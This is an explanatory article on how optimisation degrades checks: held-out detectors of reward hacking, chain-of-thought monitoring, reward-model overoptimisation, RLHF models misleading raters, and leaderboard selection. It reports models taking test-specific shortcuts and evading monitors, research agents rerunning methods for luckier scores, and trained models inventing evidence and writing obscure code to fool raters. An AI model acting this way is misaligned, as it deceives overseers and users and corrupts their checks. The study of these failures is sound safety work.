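A held-out detector is useful only if it stays accurate while the developer trains against something else. In 2026 Aether Research, an AI safety group, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. The model wrote programs for short coding problems and earned a reward when a program passed a visible test. An easy shortcut was to write a program that gave only the answers this test expected. Models that did not use this shortcut reached at most about 60% on the task, so using it earned more reward.

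In every run except the controls, the researchers subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with one detector's suspicion score for the model's answer. The other five detectors had no effect on the reward. Four of the six used a language model to rate suspicion, either the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or the stronger DeepSeek-chat, each with or without access to the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. The other two were probes that read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so a probe could get worse only because the text had changed.

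Aether measured discrimination with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which compares the average suspicion score of shortcuts with that of honest solutions:

d′ = (average for shortcuts − average for honest solutions) / σ,

where σ is the typical standard deviation of the scores within each group. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, d′ is another way of writing AUROC, the measure that Li and colleagues used for test recognition. The conversion is AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The last column of the table assumes that the two groups have equal spread.

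| d′ | AUROC | Shortcuts caught if 1% of honest solutions raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 1.25 | 0.81 | 14% |
| 1.81 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 3.29 | 0.99 | 83% |
| 3.75 | 0.996 | 92% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.81 misses most shortcuts unless its user accepts many false alarms.

### Evasion and lost discrimination

A detector can stop catching shortcuts even though its scores still separate them from honest solutions equally well. Suppose shortcuts average 0.9 for suspicion and honest solutions average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group, and the detector flags scores above 0.7. After training, the averages fall to 0.5 and 0.1. The detector now misses almost every shortcut, but the averages are still four standard deviations apart (d′ = 4), so lowering the threshold to 0.3 restores the old performance.

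Aether calls this evasion, and uses a separate term, degradation, for a fall in d′. When evasion occurs without degradation, the detector still separates misaligned answers from the rest as well as it did before, but it needs a new threshold. Setting that threshold requires a sample of the new model's answers, correctly labelled by a person or another trustworthy check.

In Aether's runs, evasion tended to spread from one detector to another more than degradation did. If that holds elsewhere, a held-out detector that seems to have stopped flagging misalignment may still be useful once it is recalibrated. Aether is unsure how seriously to take this result.

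A detector can also get worse without being evaded. In one run, the researchers trained against the weaker language model that could read the chain of thought. The stronger language model could also read it and was kept out of training, but its AUROC still fell from 0.996 to 0.810. It continued to rate shortcuts as suspicious but began to rate honest solutions as suspicious too. In the same run, the weaker language models and both probes lost all ability to distinguish shortcuts from honest solutions.

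If a detector of this kind judged whole models in MacDermott's example, with its threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, the fall would reduce the share of passing models that are aligned from 78% to 23%. This would happen even though the developer had held this detector out and trained against something else.

That was an unusually bad run. Across the experiment as a whole, the results were mixed:

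| Training against | Effect on the detectors held out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Most got slightly worse, probably because the model took the shortcut more often |
| The stronger language model | Most got better at telling shortcuts from honest work, compared with the runs that had no penalty |
| The weaker language model | The probes got worse |
| A probe | All the language-model detectors got much worse, perhaps more so than the other probe |

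The model rarely fooled the stronger language model, even when training against it. When it did make some progress, its shortcuts also looked less suspicious to the other detectors, and the weaker language model's scores fell by at least as much. This is a little worrying because it suggests that a model able to beat the best detector might beat the rest too. But the progress was typically only a drop in the suspicion score from 1.0 to 0.9, so that conclusion extrapolates a long way from the results.

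Aether warns readers not to rely heavily on any one of these relationships. Its few dozen training runs all used the same starting model and environment, and many of the error bars are wide. The researchers can't explain why the detector they trained against sometimes degraded less than the held-out ones. Before the experiment, they could not have predicted whether training against language models would help or harm the probes, or vice versa.

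A detector can lose accuracy even when it has no influence on training, and this result does seem solid. Two detectors can make independent mistakes about an untrained model, but those mistakes can stop being independent once training changes what the model writes. Aether thinks companies that train against one kind of detector and evaluate with another will often be fine, but that they should measure how much accuracy the second detector loses instead of assuming it loses none.

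The degradation usually built up gradually, so a developer could catch it by checking her held-out detectors at intervals during training. But if she adjusts the training whenever a held-out detector gets worse, she is optimising against that detector too.

### What graders may see

AI companies already apply a version of MacDermott's advice to the chain of thought. A model that plans to cheat often writes the plan down, so its reasoning is a useful place to look for misbehaviour. The reasoning may stop being useful for this if training penalises what it contains.

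On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which automated graders score a model's attempts at a task and the scores determine how the model changes. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that graders not be given the model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments, and setting blocking thresholds for how often models recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI is therefore proposing to train models on their actions and reserve their reasoning for monitoring.

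The rule applies only to grading, so the chain of thought can still be used elsewhere in training. In the original version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for teaching models to follow safety rules, the model first learns by imitating examples that include both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning is hidden from the judge only in the later reinforcement-learning stage. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the imitation stage as fairly harmless but acknowledges that the argument for this is vague.

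It also cites a more precise account by Kaufmann and colleagues of when grading the reasoning does harm. They divide a model's reward into one part for the final output and another for the chain of thought. In their experiments, monitoring got worse when the two parts conflicted. For example, the first part might reward cheating while the second penalises any mention of it. They predict no harm from rewards that don't conflict, such as a reward for clear writing in a task where clarity doesn't affect the result. If this is right, a complete ban on grading the reasoning is stricter than necessary, but a company can more easily check whether it has obeyed a ban than whether two rewards conflict.

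Even a simple ban has proved hard to follow. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) reports that the company exposed the reasoning of some recent models to graders by mistake. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

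Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error also affected Opus 4.6.

These incidents probably did less harm than a deliberate attempt to train away suspicious reasoning would have. They matter because both companies wrongly believed they were keeping the reasoning out of training. Outsiders who hear that a company keeps a measure out of training should want to know how it checks.

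Keeping graders away from the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, either. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so pressure on one can change the other, as it did with Aether's detectors. OpenAI has therefore tried to measure the effect directly. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce it meaningfully. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This is roughly what Aether recommends, though Aether would also want to know how the company responds to a bad result during training.

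### Checking automated fixes

Automated research makes the question more pressing because an AI system can try far more training methods against a detector than a person can. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, running them and comparing scores on three to five public benchmarks. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total.

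The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve but never saw the test questions. To stop them from concentrating on one benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that raises a model's score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. If it does that on two benchmarks but closes none of the gap on a third, its overall score is zero.

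The researchers used two further measures to check whether the gains were real. The first was a held-out benchmark that the agents were never shown or told about, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the public benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. The second measure was Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation and then rates the result. On Petri, the selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

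To choose a method for the Petri test, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one with the highest score on the held-out benchmark. They therefore call that benchmark a validation set for this choice and treat Petri, on which they had selected nothing, as the test. Selection does not bias the held-out result for the top method on the public benchmarks, because they had not used the held-out scores to choose that method.

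Some of the held-out benchmarks are better audits than others. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in what it reads, the held-out benchmark tested the model in a different setting, where it used software tools. For power seeking, the held-out test used different games from the same benchmark the agents had been optimising. That makes it closer to the parallel form in the 1991 school study, which missed most of the score inflation in mathematics. Petri guards against this similarity between tests by generating new scenarios. But it uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to run the conversation and to rate it, so it could share blind spots with the Claude model that devised the fixes.

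Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have been important, since the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one. In its summary, Anthropic emphasises that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Those figures come from the benchmarks the agents were optimising. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

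The agents also looked for ways to exploit that noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 methods. However, the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

To check for side effects, the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities, but with only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

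In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time optimising the Petri score directly. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri had been a held-out test for the small models but was now the target, so the 65% is much weaker evidence of alignment than the earlier Petri results. Comparing the two versions of Opus on scenarios that came from neither Petri nor a Claude model would be more informative.

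## Reward models checked by fresh human ratings

Many developers also train language models on human ratings of their answers. People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a sample of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions then serve as the training score. Developers can later check the reward model by asking people to rate new answers and comparing these fresh, held-out ratings with its predictions.

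### How training from ratings works

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in three steps:

1. People see two summaries of the same post and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns from these choices to give any summary a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy, so that its summaries score higher.

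The difference between two scores is a prediction in log odds. If one summary scores a point more than another, the reward model predicts that a person will choose it 73% of the time. For a two-point difference the figure is 88%. Training the reward model minimises the average of

−log σ(score of chosen summary − score of rejected summary),

where σ converts log odds to a probability. A confident wrong prediction therefore costs much more than a hesitant one.

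A reward model is less reliable for summaries unlike those it learned from. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of

log(probability under the new policy / probability under the original model).

The KL divergence between the new policy and the original model is zero if the two behave identically. If the new policy gives only answers from the top 1% of the original model's answers, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

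People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to summaries by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explain some of the improvement, but people still preferred the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length.

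### People stopped agreeing with the score

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using penalties of different strengths to vary how far each policy was optimised. People then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement, but people's preference for the summaries peaked and then fell. Eventually, the model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

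One way this could happen is through the reward model's bias towards length, which a policy can exploit by writing longer summaries. When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

ROUGE, an older automatic metric, also became less accurate, although nobody was optimising it. It counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. It matched people's choices about 57% of the time for summaries by the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries by the model trained on human ratings. The reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time on that model's summaries. Aether's held-out detectors also lost accuracy despite being kept out of training.

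### Replacing people with a larger model

Human ratings are too expensive for tracing the rise and fall in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true result.

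They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score starts at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation.

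Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The score returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. The score returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and that the proxy's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

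| Answers per question | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

A developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. But going from 100 answers to 1,400 barely raises the gold score, despite taking 14 times as many samples, and going beyond 1,400 lowers it. The fall is slow: the score would return to zero only at about 200 billion answers, far more than anyone will sample. Reinforcement learning can optimise much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, its gold score peaks at 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and returns to zero at 148 nats.

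Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still fit when they checked it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Halving β in the example doubles both the distance of the peak and its height. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Larger policies gained less from the training but did not overoptimise sooner.

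In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It didn't yield a better gold score at any given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

### Using the fresh ratings

A developer can use fresh ratings to decide when to stop optimising, but this is a form of feedback and can inflate the rating of the version she keeps. The inflation should be small. If she uses 1,000 independent ratings between 0 and 1 to pick the best of 20 saved versions, the information bound for reused tests limits the average inflation to about 0.04.

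She could instead train a new reward model on the fresh ratings and continue. Gao and colleagues work out what their curve would predict for this. If k rounds of reinforcement learning each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the example, four rounds would raise the gold score at the old peak from 1.8 to 4.3. The formula can't hold for very large k, and the researchers had not tested it. Ratings used for retraining also can no longer serve as a check, so the developer needs new ones to judge the result.

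### Why extreme errors matter

Garrabrant's counterexample with normal distributions showed that noise in a score doesn't by itself make quality fall as the score rises, so something else must explain the decline.

One possible explanation is a small number of enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. In their analysis, whether a KL penalty can protect V depends on the tail of X, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

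Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The original model then gives an answer with an error above 10,000 once in a trillion times. A new policy that gives such answers once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by at least 10. The cost in KL divergence is about

0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000000001) ≈ 0.02 nats.

That is a very small KL divergence, and 999 answers in a thousand are no better than before. With normally distributed errors, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence but are no more useful than the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value V, and V has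 no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes V grow without limit.

The same division appears without a KL penalty, when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold. When the errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually means that almost every answer that passes does so because of a huge error, and the average true value of those answers returns to what it was without selection.

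Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require over 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03. They could not search every possible text, so rare, larger errors may exist.

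If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. For example, long answers might be better on average in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length. Strong optimisation would then produce answers so long that their length makes them worse, and the reward model would overrate these answers most.

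Optimisation can fail when a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer, even if they average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores will go to ordinary answers that it happened to overrate. The errors must therefore be independent of quality for the tails to determine whether optimisation works, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition.

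### Stopping before the decline

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that a decline can occur without any random error. A simple case is a student planning ten hours of preparation for an exam. An hour of learning adds a point to her score, while an hour of practising test tricks adds 1.5 points but no knowledge. If she always adds hours to her plan in the proportion that raises her score fastest, she fills the ten hours with four of learning and six of tricks. She can then raise her score only by replacing learning with tricks. As she revises the plan, the knowledge she would gain from it rises from zero to four hours' worth and then falls back to zero, while her score keeps rising.

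Karwowski and colleagues treat each possible policy as a point inside a many-sided shape with flat walls, and each reward as a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, the first steps in the proxy's direction increase both. But when the path hits a wall, it has to turn, and the turn that most increases the proxy may reduce the true reward. In small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

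This picture gives a rule for stopping. If the developer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, a step less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction can't reduce the true reward. She stops when the path turns further than that. For the student, the two directions are 56° apart, so the path can turn by up to 34°. Following the wall requires a turn of 79°, so the student should stop as soon as her time runs out.

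Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping this way avoids the decline. In the tests reported in the preprint of their paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the rule always prevented the decline but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer this cautious also stops early in the many cases where further optimisation would have been fine.

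The guarantee depends on θ, which can't be calculated from the proxy alone. Calculating it requires a separate estimate of the true reward, such as one from fresh human ratings, and underestimating θ would remove the protection. The proof assumes a simple decision problem and an optimiser that always takes the steepest path. It is better evidence about why declines happen than about when to stop training a language model.

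### Newer reward models

Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that adjust the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in d, the form they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem.

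In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a new law that also accounts for how much comparison data the reward model learned from. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The gold standard was again a model, so the result is about how well one model imitates another.

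*AdaptEvo* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 30 September 2026) does include human judgments. It trained a language model to decide whether social-media posts broke written rules. In its main method, the reward combined an outcome score for agreeing with a human reviewer's label and a process score from another language model, which rated the reasoning against a list of criteria.

In one run, the language model Kimi-K3 rated the reasoning with a simplified list of criteria. The process score approached 0.98 out of 1 while the outcome score fell from 0.615 to 0.464. The same pattern appeared with a different evaluator, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, as the outcome score fell from 0.569 to 0.455. But in another run with Kimi-K3 as the evaluator, both scores rose. So a developer can't assume that an evaluator certified once will work for every list of criteria and every policy.

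Wan and colleagues say the falling outcomes are consistent with the policy gaming the process score, but the runs differed in both their criteria and their starting policies, so the curves can't show the cause. Whatever the cause, an average of 0.98 leaves little room to distinguish good reasoning from bad. To fix this, the researchers look for criteria on which almost every answer gets full marks and replace them with ones that separate answers to the same case.

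The human labels were also imperfect, as four reviewers disagreed on 20.9% of the training cases. When Wan and colleagues trained only on agreement with the labels, the training reward rose slightly, but accuracy on later posts under changed rules fell from 54.5% after 10 steps to 51.9% after 60. The untrained model scored 53.3%. The rule change may explain part of the drop, since a model can fit the old rules too closely without gaming the reward.

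### Raters who accept wrong answers

All of these checks assume that the gold standard, whether a person or a model, can recognise a good answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this for people, using tasks with known correct answers. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues paid both groups more for correct decisions. The raters judged answers from models before and after training, without knowing which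 was which.

The reading model was trained against one of two reward models. The first had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the second from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. In all three set-ups, training hardly increased the share of correct answers, but raters approved of the answers more often.

| Training signal | Increase in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
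|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: unhurried ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The raters' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

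Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the raters' extra errors. A few gullible people didn't cause the result either, since between 71% and 90% of the raters in each set-up made more errors after training.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The original model often defended one answer and then the other, which made its errors easier to spot. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests raters typically wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program failed the rater's first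 test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

These results have some weaknesses. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of well over 3,000 words, and the raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. Raters with more time might have been misled less often, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' time or skill. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old. The programming result depends on ten raters and is only just significant (p = 0.049).

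Wen and colleagues trained the programming model on test results rather than human approval. They first studied how their raters checked programs, found that they relied on a few simple tests, and then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63). But the training used information about these raters, so their judgment was contaminated before they saw an answer from the trained model. The Chatbot Arena set-up is a cleaner test, because the votes came from other people doing a different task.

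As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, and these models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. This counts against the explanation that the other models simply became more fluent, and that raters had previously caught wrong answers because they were badly written. Correctness also improved in the control, so faulty training code doesn't explain why the other models failed to improve.

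### Why a new rater may not be independent

The raters in the Chatbot Arena set-up had played no part in the training, and nobody fed their ratings back into it. They still failed as a check because they shared weaknesses with the people whose votes had trained the reward model. Both groups, for example, are impressed by arguments that sound authoritative.

Splitting the reward model's error into two parts shows what fresh human ratings can detect. Suppose the proxy score is V + S + E, where V is the true quality, S is an error that people in general make, and E is an error that only the reward model makes. Suppose also that the three are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If an answer scores 4 points above average, then on average 2 of those points come from quality, 1 from the shared error and 1 from the model's own error.

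A fresh rater who makes the shared error gives this answer 3 points. Her rating correctly shows that the reward model is too generous, but it overstates the real improvement by half. A hundred such raters would also average 3 points, and the result would look more certain. Averaging removes errors that differ from rater to rater, but S is the same for all of them.

The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments can reveal only E, because it defines what counts as quality. They acknowledge this and mention an earlier project in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. A second viewer watching from the same angle would also have approved. Training a new reward model on fresh ratings has the same limitation, since it corrects E each time but leaves S in place.

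In earlier OpenAI work on summaries, the hired raters thought the model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. More ratings from the same raters would have confirmed the mistake. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. High agreement shows that the raters applied the researchers' standard, but it can't reveal an error that both groups make.

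A better check lets the rater notice more, for example by giving her time to read the whole passage, a larger set of tests, or a second camera angle. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task also came from human judgment. Three to five people had chosen the answer to each question with no time limit, and their judgments exposed a failure that the three-minute raters had missed.

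## User approval in Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update

Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena. These votes also produce a public ranking that developers advertise and buyers consult, so developers have good reason to want more votes for their models. OpenAI relied on user approval even more directly in April 2025, when it trained an update of GPT-4o partly on ChatGPT users' ratings of its answers.

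### Blind votes on users' own questions

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and gets two answers side by side, from models that the site chooses and doesn't name. She can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows her the models' names only after she votes. The research group LMSYS opened the site in spring 2023, and its organisers have since renamed themselves LMArena and then Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the first 240,000 votes and found that users' votes agreed well with expert raters' votes.

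A simple win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength θ such that

probability that i beats j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

The published Arena score is 1000 + 400 log₁₀ θ. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote that isn't a tie, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance, and a lead of 10 points means a 51.4% chance.

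The organisers expected live voting to resist contamination. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* contrasts fixed benchmarks with the site's stream of new questions from real people. Developers can't memorise answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, and voters can't favour a famous name when they don't know which model they are judging.

Some of the questions were repeats. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to models made by the company Cohere. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by about 20%, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. Most questions were still new, so leaked answers probably explain little of any model's score. But a developer can still prepare for the kinds of question visitors ask and the kinds of answer they like.

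### Testing many versions in private

Singh and colleagues mainly object that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after noticing that one of their models rarely appeared on the site. This gave them an interest in the outcome, which they declare.

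"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on 5,800 battles (the site's word for comparisons), collected between January and March 2025 with a script that asked each anonymous model who had trained it. The paper identifies 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. A model's account of its own origin can be wrong, and a few variants that called themselves ChatGPT seem to have belonged to the Arena's organisers. But Meta's variants named Meta or its Llama models in several hundred answers, and the organisers didn't dispute the count in their published reply.

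Suppose that 27 variants are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes. When two models are evenly matched, the standard error of a strength measured in log odds is 2/√n for n votes. One unit of log odds is worth 173.7 Arena points, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The largest of 27 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the winner will score about 13 points too high on average.

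| Equally good variants | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 further votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 6 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 7 |

The last column assumes that each variant starts with 3,000 votes and that the site pools old and new votes. If the site counted only votes cast after the choice, the excess would disappear. Singh and colleagues use the formula √(2 ln N) for the number of standard errors, where N is the number of variants. It gives a somewhat higher figure of 16 points for 27 variants because it is an upper limit on the average.

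An excess of 13 points would make the lucky variant appear to win only 52% of its votes against an equal model, but it matters more in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the difference is ordinary noise because the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting this noise.

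Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the top scorer of 27 will score about 42 points above the average variant, and about 38 of those points will reflect a real difference in quality. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, which is about 50 points for 20 variants in their simulation. LMArena replies that they chose the spread in that simulation arbitrarily. It estimates that luck adds around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this effect fades as new votes arrive. It says any larger gain has to come from a better model.

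The organisers have the stronger statistical argument, but a "better" model here means one that wins more Arena votes. A developer who can choose among 27 variants selects for usefulness and for anything else that pleases voters, while a developer who submits a single version can't select at all. LMArena says that every developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it published this policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, although that could be because those laboratories had fewer models to test.

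### Votes and questions as training data

The site also supplies developers with data. A developer who serves a model through its own interface sees every question the site sends to that model, so a company collects more data if it has more models on the site or if its models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

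On some days, one Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers collected, while the highest figure for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. Both figures are exaggerated because they are the highest of many noisy daily estimates, each based on 100 to 200 battles. But LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

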